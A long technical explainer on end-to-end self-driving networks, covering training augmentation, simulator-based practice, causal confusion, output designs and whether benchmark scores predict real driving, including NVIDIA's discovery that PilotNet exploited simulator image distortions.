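By 2020 Bojarski and colleagues were more cautious. The amount of distortion in a shifted image depends on the size of the shift, so a network can work out the correct steering from a leaning post instead of the road. One of NVIDIA's networks did exploit the distortions. The team made them less useful as a clue by choosing at random which camera supplied each training image, so that the same final position produced different distortions.

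The team also gave each altered picture a new steering label, the command that would bring the car back to its proper position and direction in two seconds. At 72 kilometres an hour, a car covers 40 metres in that time. If it is half a metre too far left on a straight road and returns along a simple S-shaped curve, it must begin with a right-hand bend with a radius of 800 metres (1/r = 0.00125). At half the speed, it has only 20 metres and must steer four times as sharply.

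The software drew the size of each shift and rotation at random from a bell curve centred on zero, twice as wide as the variation the team had measured in human drivers. The group reported in 2020 that drivers typically deviated from the lane centre by 20 centimetres. Doubling that gives a typical shift of 40 centimetres, so about 95% of the artificial shifts would be under 80 centimetres. Larger shifts would have covered worse mistakes, but they would also have distorted the images more.

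An early field test showed that the artificial data had to include errors in direction as well as position. Before NVIDIA had a car that a computer could steer, the team tested a network on a Husky, a small wheeled robot, on a bicycle path. They had trained the network on recordings from a Ford Focus, with shifted images but no rotated ones. The robot drove for a few tens of metres and then drifted off the path. The team suspected that the network could correct its position but not its direction. A vehicle pointing three degrees off its path moves a metre sideways in about 20 metres. The team changed only the training data, adding rotated images with matching steering corrections, and the Husky then stayed on the path. This was an informal test on one path.

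### Letting the network practise

A network trained on altered still images learns how to react at one instant, close to the recorded path, but not what happens over the next few seconds as a result. To learn that, the network has to drive during training, which it can do in a simulator without endangering anyone.

An early difficulty was that simulated roads did not look like real ones. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) describes a system that learned to translate between simulated and real images while learning to steer, using steering labels only from the simulator. In a lane-following test on a real road, it drove three kilometres between interventions.

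Newer simulators start from recordings of real roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driver-assistance company comma.ai trains a network in such a simulator. The network receives camera images and outputs a curvature and an acceleration. A model of the car, including effects such as wind and delayed steering, calculates where these commands would take the car. The simulator then produces the next image from that position, and the cycle repeats.

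Training also requires a correct path from the simulated car's position, but no human driver was ever in that exact position. Comma.ai uses a second network, the plan model, to generate this path. During training, the plan model receives images and positions from a few seconds later in the human's drive, so it can predict a path from the simulated car's current position to where the human ended up. The driving network learns to follow that path, which always leads back towards good driving. The plan model fills the role of the expert in DAgger, so nobody has to label the new views by hand.

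Goff and colleagues tried two ways of producing the images. One changes the viewpoint of recorded images, much as NVIDIA did, but uses an estimate of the distance to each point instead of assuming flat ground. It works only within about four metres of the recorded position and produces false lighting at night. Other cars repeat their recorded movements, even if the simulated car swerves towards them. Here too, the driving network learned to exploit the distortions.

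The other way uses a world model, a network that predicts the next image from earlier images and the car's movement. Comma.ai trained its main version on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving. It can generate a whole new scene, but it makes its own errors. When the researchers commanded a sideways move of half a metre, the generated video showed a somewhat smaller one. Networks trained with both methods learned to stay in a lane and change lanes, and comma.ai has used them in a driver-assistance system on real roads.

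Other developers use reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error, inside a world model. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that this lets the network practise in predicted futures instead of driving a real car before every update. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that this extra training lowered an end-to-end network's collision rate and helped it complete more test scenarios. Those tests took place in simulation, so it is unclear how much of the gain carries over to real roads.

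### When the network learns the wrong cue

A network can also fail because it relies on something that predicts the driver's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a network can achieve a low error by braking only when the light is on. On the road, that network would never brake, because the light doesn't come on until it does. Covering the dashboard would solve the problem, even though it gives the network less information.

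De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but some could also see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back for testing. When the networks took control, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on the recordings but played worse.

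They found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' published results from driving tests in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far (145 units against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). The numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

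One form of this mistake keeps a stopped car from moving again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called it the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the system records ten frames a second. Perhaps three of those 300 frames show the driver starting to accelerate. A network that never accelerates from a standstill would match the driver in 99% of the frames, but the car would never leave the light.

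Codevilla and colleagues gave their network the car's speed as an input, because when to brake depends on speed. To keep the network from relying too heavily on this input, they also trained it to predict the speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space ahead. In their simulated towns, adding more recordings helped less as the data grew, and could even worsen performance in an unfamiliar town, because most of the extra driving repeated the same few simple situations.

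Inertia is most common in networks that receive their own speed or earlier commands, according to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023). DAVE-2 received neither and did not control its speed, so it could not develop this problem. A system that does all the driving must control speed, so it cannot avoid inertia as easily.

A network that starts moving more readily may also collide more often. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) therefore measured both collisions and inertia failures, which they defined as simulated trips where the car stood almost still for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. Their system reduced the scene to 128 measurements and chose the car's speed using only the two whose past values best helped to predict that speed. It had over 75% fewer inertia failures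 and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods.

### Is the problem really about causes?

De Haan and colleagues argued that a network must learn which inputs cause the expert's actions, and that it usually cannot learn this from recordings alone. They trained one network to work with any combination of its inputs switched off. They then ran it on the task a few dozen times with different combinations switched off and kept the combination that scored best. This restored most of the lost performance on the two control tasks, but they did not test it on realistic driving.

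Spencer and colleagues disagreed with the diagnosis. De Haan and colleagues had named the previous situation and action as the confounder, meaning a factor that influences both the input and the outcome. A confounder causes trouble when it is hidden, but Spencer and colleagues pointed out that nothing was hidden from the network in those experiments. With unlimited recordings that covered every situation, ordinary behaviour cloning would learn the right rule.

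On this view, the failure is another case of distribution shift, made worse by feedback. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the network learns to repeat its last action. If it brakes by mistake, that mistake becomes its next input, and it keeps braking. The DAVE team had noticed a similar effect with steering in the mid-2000s.

The disagreement matters because it affects which remedy to choose. Spencer and colleagues distinguished three cases:

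| Case | What the recordings and network allow | What is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The network can reproduce the expert exactly | More recordings |
| "Goldilocks" | The network cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the network will reach | The existing recordings and a good simulator |
| Hard | The network cannot match the expert and reaches situations the expert never visits | More answers from the expert, as in DAgger |

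They suspected that many real tasks belong in the middle row. For these tasks, engineers can use a simulator to find which situations the network tends to reach, and then give the matching human recordings more weight in training. The researchers also found that several standard research tests were easy cases, where plain behaviour cloning did very well, so success on those tests is weak evidence of success on harder problems.

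The brake-light example looks more like a hard case. A network that brakes only when the light is on will eventually be two metres from a pedestrian with the light still off. Careful drivers almost never get that close without braking, so even a very large set of recordings may contain no example of what to do next.

Spencer and colleagues accepted that de Haan's group would be right if important information were hidden from the network. This is often the case in driving. A driver may slow down after hearing a siren or seeing a car in the mirror, and a forward camera records neither. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, combined both views in one framework. It separates information that only the expert has from disturbances that neither the expert nor the network can observe, such as gusts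 of wind.

Their analysis also explains why memory can both help and harm. A network that uses the last few seconds of driving can sometimes infer what the driver knew, such as that a car was approaching from behind. But that history also contains traces of past disturbances, which can lead the network to link the driver's actions to the wrong causes. To separate the driver's knowledge from these disturbances, Shao and colleagues' method uses only the older part of the history. It assumes that disturbances far enough apart in time are unrelated. The method outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks, but they did not test it on a car.

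## How do today's end-to-end systems differ from the original steering network?

DAVE-2 output one number, the curvature to steer at that moment. That was enough to keep a car in its lane, but it gave other software little information, and nobody could tell the network to take the next exit. Later systems still learn from recorded driving, but they differ in what the network receives, what it outputs and how engineers train it.

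### A path instead of a steering command

By 2020 NVIDIA's PilotNet produced a trajectory instead of a steering command. The trajectory had 100 points spaced one metre apart, starting from the car's position. Bojarski and colleagues made the change partly because the same steering command can produce different paths in different cars and on different roads. A controller with a path can measure how far the car has strayed from it and correct the error.

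A steering command also doesn't show where the car will go next. Fifty metres before a bend, the right command is zero, as it is on a straight road. At 72 kilometres an hour, a trajectory for the next five seconds covers about 100 metres, so it already curves with the road. If a separate detector finds a parked lorry, a program can check whether the trajectory runs into it.

The training target changed too. At first it was the path the human driver had taken, but networks trained on this path and on artificially shifted images drove poorly. NVIDIA then had people mark the lane edges in the recordings, and the network learned to follow the line midway between them. PilotNet was therefore no longer pure behaviour cloning, because the driver chose the lane but the labellers determined the car's position within it.

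### Telling the network where to go

At a fork, the correct path depends on the destination, which the camera image doesn't show. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) also gave the network a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection". They tested the method in a simulated city and on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck in a residential area. In both tests, the vehicle steered by camera and responded to the commands.

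*Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (Wang, Ścibior and Wood, 2019) reports that a network often learns to ignore the navigation command when it is simply added to the other inputs. A likely reason is that the road goes only one way in most recorded frames, so the command rarely affects the steering. The usual remedy was a branched network, in which shared layers process the image and each command selects its own set of final layers.

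PilotNet's in-car version used a similar arrangement. It had a copy of its last layers for each of seven manoeuvres, so one image yielded seven trajectories:

- stay in the lane
- the first or second half of a lane change to the left
- the first or second half of a lane change to the right
- the left or right branch where the road splits

A navigation system outside the network chose among the commands. The commands made such networks more useful in cities, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that they did not solve distribution shift.

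### Outputs that people can read

When a network outputs only a path, engineers have few clues about why a path was wrong. UniAD, a research system from 2023, brings back much of the structure of a modular pipeline. It has parts for detecting and tracking road users, mapping the road, predicting movement, estimating which areas will be occupied, and planning. Unlike in a modular pipeline, the planning goal shapes all of these parts.

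In this kind of joint training, each task has its own error, and the training program reduces a weighted sum of these errors. Backpropagation carries the planning error back through the prediction and perception layers. If the system misses a car parked in a side street and another braking just ahead, a detector trained alone might weight the two mistakes equally. In joint training, missing the car ahead also makes the planned path wrong, so that mistake leads to a larger correction.

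Engineers can display and check a network's intermediate outputs, but training the network to produce them usually requires data with labelled objects and lanes. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues also point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) that such outputs give clues about a network's understanding of a scene but little insight into its inner workings.

### Choosing among many paths

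A network that predicts a single path can still average two good paths into a bad one. Many recent planners instead score a set of candidate paths. Some use a fixed list, while others generate new candidates for every scene.

The Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS), an October 2026 planner by Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University, uses one camera and has four stages. It generates 50 candidate trajectories per scene. The team built it mainly to study its internal features, some of which turned out to track the route and the car's speed.

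When a car approaches a junction at 10 metres per second on a route that turns left, SMTS receives the front camera image and the car's last four seconds of motion. The motion record has 16 entries, each with a position, velocity and acceleration along two axes, for a total of 96 numbers. Three more numbers indicate whether the route goes straight, left or right. In this case, the number for left is 1 and the other two are 0.

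**Visual encoding.** Software resizes and crops the image to 512 × 512 pixels. A vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them, turns it into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each a list of 384 numbers. The team used a pretrained transformer, kept its weights fixed, and trained only a small convolutional adapter on top. During training, the system also estimated scene depth from the adapter's output, which encouraged the adapter to preserve geometry.

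In query conditioning, one trained layer converts the 99 motion and route numbers into a "query", another list of 384 numbers. The motion and route numbers enter the network only through this query. Earlier research had shown that a planner can do well in open-loop tests using little more than the car's past motion, a shortcut like relying on the dashboard brake light. The team wanted to make the network combine the motion with the image.

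**Proposal decoding.** The query passes through four transformer blocks. Each block compares it with all the image tokens, gives every token a weight, and uses the weighted combination to update the query. A small fully connected network then turns the final query into 50 plans. Each plan has 20 steps of a quarter of a second, with an acceleration and a turning rate for each step. Simple equations convert these into positions:

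new position = old position + speed × 0.25 s, in the current direction

new direction = old direction + turning rate × 0.25 s

new speed = old speed + acceleration × 0.25 s

Suppose one plan begins by braking at 2 metres per second squared and turning left at 0.1 radians per second. After the first step, the car has moved 2.5 metres forward, slowed to 9.5 metres per second and turned 1.4 degrees to the left. After the second, it is 4.87 metres ahead of where it started and six centimetres to the left. Continuing for 20 steps gives a five-second path.

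**Proposal scoring.** For each path, another small network combines the positions with the final query to estimate the average distance, in metres, between that path and the one a human driver took. SMTS selects the path with the lowest estimate. If a slow left turn scores 0.9, a faster one 1.6 and driving straight on 7.5, it selects the slow turn.

The training method helps to keep the candidates distinct. For each recording, the program corrects only the five candidates closest to the human's path, so a recorded right turn need not shift the left-turn candidates towards the right. The scoring also favours a path that drivers took over an average of their paths. If seven in ten drivers went right at a fork, and the two paths are a distance D apart, the right-hand path is on average 0.3D from what the drivers did, the left-hand path 0.7D and a path midway between them 0.5D. An accurate scorer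 would choose the right-hand path, whereas a network trained on squared error would steer between the two. If the drivers had split evenly, all three paths would tie unless the route input indicated which way to go.

On average, the path SMTS's actual scorer selected ranked only 16.7th out of 50 for closeness to the human driver's path, so closer candidates were usually available. Its selected paths were still slightly closer than those of three comparable planners, with an average error of 1.40 metres against 1.48 to 1.50. These tests were open-loop, meaning SMTS planned paths for recordings from Waymo but did not control a car.

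### Adding language

Some situations are so rare that even a large set of driving recordings may contain few examples. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, has learned about many such situations from other sources. A vision-language-action model also produces a driving action.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, uses reasoning traces, which are written explanations that accompany driving decisions. Human labellers and an automatic labelling system produced the traces. NVIDIA trained the model with supervised examples and reinforcement learning, built a language-model evaluator to assess the traces, and tested the system in a vehicle.

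Producing text may take longer than a moving car has to react. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial awareness on their own. Waymo uses one to give hints to a faster system. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lane may be clear, but the language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

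Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a different compromise in a talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Engineers can train a network to produce reasoning and then leave that output out when the car is driving, in the hope that the network's weights retain what it learned. It is still unclear how much language improves a system's driving, as opposed to its ability to answer questions about driving.

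### What Tesla, Wayve and Waymo have disclosed

The companies building today's end-to-end systems publish much less about their designs than NVIDIA did about DAVE-2. Most of what is public comes from their own talks, blog posts and release notes, which outsiders cannot check against the software.

Tesla's description is the closest to the original idea. The network it introduced in 2024 replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets, according to release notes reported in 42HOW's *End-to-End*. Elluswamy says the network receives video from eight cameras, along with audio, navigation instructions and the car's speed and steering, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Unlike DAVE-2, which had no memory, Tesla's network needs to remember things such as who reached a stop sign first. Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of input would amount to about two billion tokens.

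The same network can also produce outputs that people can read. In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy listed traffic lights, road boundaries and a three-dimensional picture of occupied space. He said these help with training and debugging, but that only the control commands matter in the car. According to Tesla's announcement in *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, the network has also generated the realistic view of the surroundings on the driver's screen since November 2026.

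Tesla's training now goes beyond copying drivers. Its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) says the company upgraded its reinforcement-learning stage to handle rare cases better. The system is also starting to learn route choice. The version 15 release notes, printed in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe a model trained on the fleet's route preferences that for now covers the start and end of a trip. Musk has said version 15 has roughly ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, but techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* notes that Tesla has not published the number.

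Wayve's system also turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, according to the Reuters report in TimesLIVE. Unlike Tesla's, it can work with many combinations of sensors and chips, so Wayve can license it to different carmakers. Engineers do not need to map a city in detail first. Reuters says the system also produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths. That suggests some intermediate structure, but Reuters does not make clear whether the map is part of the driving network or a separate check on it.

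Waymo explicitly rejects a pure pixels-to-steering design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs recognisable objects as well as embeddings, lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes.
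- A "world decoder" takes in both sets of results, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

The parts of Waymo's model pass each other embeddings, which are learned numerical representations, so the later parts are not limited to a list of objects. Waymo says that errors measured in training can be passed back to adjust the whole model. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller network to reproduce its behaviour, a method called distillation. The smaller network has a similar structure and also takes detailed maps as input. A separate system checks every trajectory it proposes, because Waymo considers a single opaque network too hard to trust.

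### Which systems still go from pixels to control?

In the table, "narrow" means one network turns sensor data into the control command, and "broad" means only that engineers train the parts together. The entries for the three companies come from the companies' own descriptions or press reports.

| System | Driving output | Sense in which it is end-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Curvature | Narrow: pixels to control |
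| Tesla FSD | Steering and acceleration | Narrow, with navigation and other inputs added |
| PilotNet (2020) | Seven trajectories | One network up to the path, then a separate controller |
| SMTS | One of 50 trajectories | Broad, but with a fixed image encoder |
| UniAD | Trajectory | Broad: distinct parts trained jointly |
| Waymo | Trajectory, checked separately | Broad: distinct parts trained jointly |
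| Wayve | Driving decisions | Described as direct, but the internal design is unclear |

Comma.ai's network, which outputs a curvature and an acceleration, also fits the narrow sense. SMTS is harder to classify. It has no hand-written stages for finding lanes or other road users, although fixed equations of motion convert the network's accelerations and turning rates into paths. But its planning error never changes the image transformer, and the team also kept the scoring error from changing the layers that generate the candidates. In DAVE-2, by contrast, the steering error adjusted every filter, including those that processed the pixels.

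## Do test scores predict how a network will drive?

Road tests take time, carry some risk and are hard to repeat exactly, so engineers first judge a new network by its score in a simpler test. The simplest is an open-loop test, which needs only recordings. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well a network's steering error on recordings predicts its driving in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*.

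Researchers trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, a simulator with towns, traffic, pedestrians and changeable weather. The networks had between 4 and 12 convolutional layers and learned from between 12 minutes and 80 hours of driving. A program controlled the throttle and brakes, so the networks only steered. At 11 stages of training, the researchers measured each network's squared error on recorded driving. They then had it attempt 25 trips in a town and weather that were not in its training data.

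The team used a correlation coefficient to measure how closely steering error was related to the share of completed trips. Ignoring its sign, the coefficient is 0 when two measurements have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they fit a straight line exactly. Among the better half of the networks, it was only 0.39, so steering error accounted for about 15% (0.39²) of the variation in the share of completed trips.

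Three of the networks had almost identical squared errors on recordings from the unfamiliar town (0.0065 or 0.0066), but they completed one, nine and fourteen of the 25 trips. In another pair with similar errors, one network crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. Their steering looked about equally good over time, except that the network that crashed made a large error during a turn.

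### How equal errors lead to different driving

An average over frames does not show whether the errors come singly or in a run, or how the network steers once the car is out of position. Take a ten-minute drive at 36 kilometres an hour, with 30 frames a second or 18,000 in all, and two made-up networks that output a curvature as DAVE-2 did. Network A steers too far left by 0.001 in every frame. Network B is exactly right except in 45 frames, where it is wrong by 0.02. Their mean squared errors are equal:

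A: 0.001² = 0.000001

B: (45 / 18,000) × 0.02² = 0.000001

The bias does little harm if A has learned to steer back to the lane centre, as DAVE-2 did from its shifted images. With DAVE-2's two-second correction, the car settles about 10 centimetres left of centre, where the correction to the right cancels the bias. If A learned only from images of a centred car, nothing cancels the bias, and on a straight road the car drifts a metre off its line after 45 metres.

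How far B strays depends on when its errors occur. If the 45 errors are scattered through the drive, each turns the car by less than half a degree, and the network corrects it in the following frames. If they all come at the start of a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the network steers straight ahead for a second and a half. The car covers 15 metres in that time and ends up 2.25 metres outside the curve.

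The recordings behind the 0.39 correlation came from a single forward camera on a well-driven car, so they contained little evidence of how a network would steer from a bad position. When Codevilla and colleagues used recordings with random disturbances added to the steering, the correlation rose to 0.54. Using three cameras, two of them angled to the sides, raised it to 0.77.

The choice of error measure also mattered. On the original recordings, absolute error, which gives large misses less weight, had a correlation of 0.61 with driving performance. A measure that checked only whether the network chose left, straight or right reached 0.65. Adding up the errors over several frames, which should expose a steady bias, did not improve the correlation further. These figures all come from simulation. The team expected the correlation between error and driving to be weak on real roads too, but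 were less sure about the details.

### DAVE-2's simulator

NVIDIA's answer in 2016 was a closed-loop test built from recorded video. Bojarski and colleagues first marked the lane centre by hand for every frame. The simulator then ran in a loop:

1. It altered the first frame to show the view from the lane centre and passed it to the network.
2. The network output a steering command.
3. A mathematical model of the car calculated its new position and direction.
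4. The simulator altered the next recorded frame to match, and the cycle repeated.

If the simulated car moved more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The test routes covered about 100 miles and three hours of driving on highways, local roads and residential streets.

The team converted the number of interventions into "autonomy", an estimate of the share of time the network could drive. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, long enough for a person to take over, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering:

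autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed seconds) × 100%

Each intervention counts as six seconds, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. At 98%, interventions take up 2% of the time, which means one every 6 / 0.02 = 300 seconds. A network with that score would need help every five minutes, or 36 times on the three-hour test. Halving the number of interventions would raise the score by only one point, to 99%.

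The team reported that DAVE-2 steered the car about 98% of the time on a typical road drive. That corresponds to one intervention every five minutes only if each intervention on the road lasted six seconds.

By 2020 NVIDIA was using mean distance between failures (MDBF) as its main measure. Its simulator had also dropped the one-metre rule and instead recorded a failure whenever a wheel touched a lane boundary.

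### How PilotNet cheated

NVIDIA's later simulator, the Augmented Resimulator, also altered recorded video to match the simulated car's position. Real video includes glare, road textures and camera flaws that are hard to reproduce with computer graphics, and it let engineers replay the exact scene of a failure on the road. But the simulated car could not take an exit that the recording car had passed, and the altered images had distortions, such as leaning posts, that also appeared in NVIDIA's shifted training images.

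At first, networks that scored better in the Resimulator also drove better on the road, but in mid-2019 this stopped being true. The team had added training data, adjusted the network's design and changed how they sampled the recordings. The simulated MDBF kept rising, but the car's driving on the road became less stable.

The first clue came when the team accidentally included recordings of lane changes in the simulator tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane performed these lane changes perfectly, because they were following the path of the human driver who had made the recording.

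Bojarski and colleagues worked out that the distortions grow with the size of the shift, so there are almost none on the human's own path. A network could therefore learn from the training images to retrace that path by steering towards the position with the least distortion. A camera on a real road produces no such distortions, so the network lost a cue it had relied on.

The team kept the changes that improved the simulator score, and some of those changes unintentionally made the network rely more on the distortions. The team later compared this tuning to gradient descent carried out by people. Removing lamp posts from the images would not have been enough, because networks used shortcuts even on artificial images of a flat world, apparently by relying on pixel-level traces that people cannot see.

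The team measured the problem by recording the same route on New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice, with the driver keeping near the left edge of the lane the first time and near the right edge the second. They then ran each network in the simulator on both recordings. A network that follows the road should take the same position in the lane both times, while one that follows the distortions moves towards the side where the human drove.

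They called the effect "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA, and scored it as follows:

MAPA score = ½ × | (y_L − y_avg) / y_HL + (y_R − y_avg) / y_HR | × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre, in metres, on the left-biased and right-biased recordings, and y_avg is the average of the two. The human driver's distances are y_HL and y_HR. Distances are positive to the left and negative to the right.

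In the paper's example, the human drove one metre left of centre and then one metre right, while the network drove half a metre left and then half a metre right. The average, y_avg, is zero, so the score is

½ × | 0.5 / 1 + (−0.5) / (−1) | × 100% = 50%

A network that copied the human's position exactly would score 100%. Subtracting y_avg removes any constant bias in the network's position, so a network that always drove 0.3 metres left of centre would score 0%. A low score therefore rules out copying the human's position but does not show that the network drives well.

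Networks trained to follow the human driver's path often had MAPA scores above 50%. Training them to follow the labelled lane centre instead brought the scores below 5%. Drivers wander within their lane, so with the new target an undistorted image might come from a car slightly left of centre and require a correction to the right. The amount of distortion therefore no longer reliably matched the correct answer. The team reported that the retrained networks drove very well on the road.

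### Good scores without a camera

Academic researchers ran into a similar problem with nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. The usual open-loop test on nuScenes measures how far a planned path is from the one the human driver took over the next three seconds.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network that received no images. Its 21 inputs described the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and whether it should go left, straight or right. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a much more complex planner that used cameras. The direction command revealed part of the answer because it depended on where the human driver went next. Without it, the error was still only 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues called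 their network an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

VAD also received the car's speed and acceleration. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much it relied on these inputs. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images but halved the speed it received, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

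The shortcut works because the car is driving straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and continuing at the same speed is then usually close to what the human did. The measure also leaves out whether a planned path crosses the edge of the road. Li and colleagues counted these crossings and found that blanking VAD's cameras raised the rate from 2.5% to 3.7%. Their own camera-free network crossed more often than VAD with working cameras.

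### What the current benchmarks measure

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that still uses real recordings but scores the consequences of a path instead of its distance from the human's. The network receives real sensor data and plans four seconds of driving. A simple simulation, viewed from above, then moves the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

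no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1. Leaving the road or causing a collision with another road user makes the whole score zero. Progress compares the distance covered with the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover. The time-to-collision part falls to zero if the car comes too close to hitting something. A safe, comfortable path with 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 92%.

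NAVSIM excludes easy scenes, where keeping the same speed and direction already scored over 80%. It also excludes scenes where the human driver scored under 80%, often because of labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, keeping the same speed and direction scored 22%, down from 79% before filtering, while human drivers scored 95%.

NAVSIM's second version adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that it also includes scenes that start with the car shifted or rotated. But many researchers still use the first version, in which the network plans only once per scene. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that this version does not measure how a network drives over a long period among road users who react to it.

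Bench2Drive tests how a network drives in the CARLA simulator. It has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of interaction, according to *SparseDriveV2* (2026). The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 42. A separate success rate measures the share of routes completed without any offence.

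Waymo's WOD-E2E focuses on rare situations, such as roadworks and complicated junctions. Human raters judge possible paths for each scene, and the Rater Feedback Score measures how closely a network's path matches the ones they prefer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classes WOD-E2E as an open-loop test, so it cannot show whether a network would recover from its own mistakes.

Recent NAVSIM scores are close to the human level. DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers*, scored 94.6 on the first version of NAVSIM after training with extra simulated scenes. On Bench2Drive, the planner SparseDriveV2 had a driving score of 89 but completed only 70% of routes without an offence. On WOD-E2E, Gagvani and colleagues reported a Rater Feedback Score of 7.765 for their single-camera planner, SMTS, slightly ahead of DrivoR's 7.645.

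### Do the newer scores predict driving?

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners tested both on recordings and on Bench2Drive. It uses rank correlation, which compares only the order of the planners. For seven planners, distance from the human path had no significant correlation with the driving score (−0.36). UniAD had the smallest distance error of the seven but the second-worst driving score. For eight planners with NAVSIM results, the correlation between those results and the driving score was 0.90.

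| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes without an offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 | 31.4% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 | 29.8% |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16.4% |

NAVSIM clearly separates the weakest planners from the rest but is less useful for choosing among the best. Among the top five, the rank correlation drops to 0.6, which could easily be chance with so few planners. The same planner's driving score can also vary by about five points between runs.

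SafeDrive is the largest exception. It had the best NAVSIM results of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came fifth in driving score on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow, but their data make this doubtful. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both had higher driving scores, and the version of the driving score in the table leaves out the penalty for slow driving.

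Such mismatches may also arise because other cars in NAVSIM never react to the planner. If the planner cuts in front of another car, that car stays on its recorded path, whereas in CARLA it may brake or swerve and create a new danger. Small faults also have more time to grow over a full CARLA route than in NAVSIM's four seconds.

Open-loop scores may be more reliable for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as one family of models grew. The relationship did not hold across different designs.

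The closed-loop driving in the 2026 comparison was simulated in CARLA, so the 0.90 correlation links one simulated score to another and does not show how well either predicts driving on real roads. NVIDIA compared its simulator with a real car and found that simulator scores stopped matching performance on the road after the team had repeatedly tuned its networks to improve those scores. Public benchmarks also encourage teams to tune for the score. NAVSIM's first competition received 463 entries from 143 teams.

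## How well do end-to-end systems drive on real roads?

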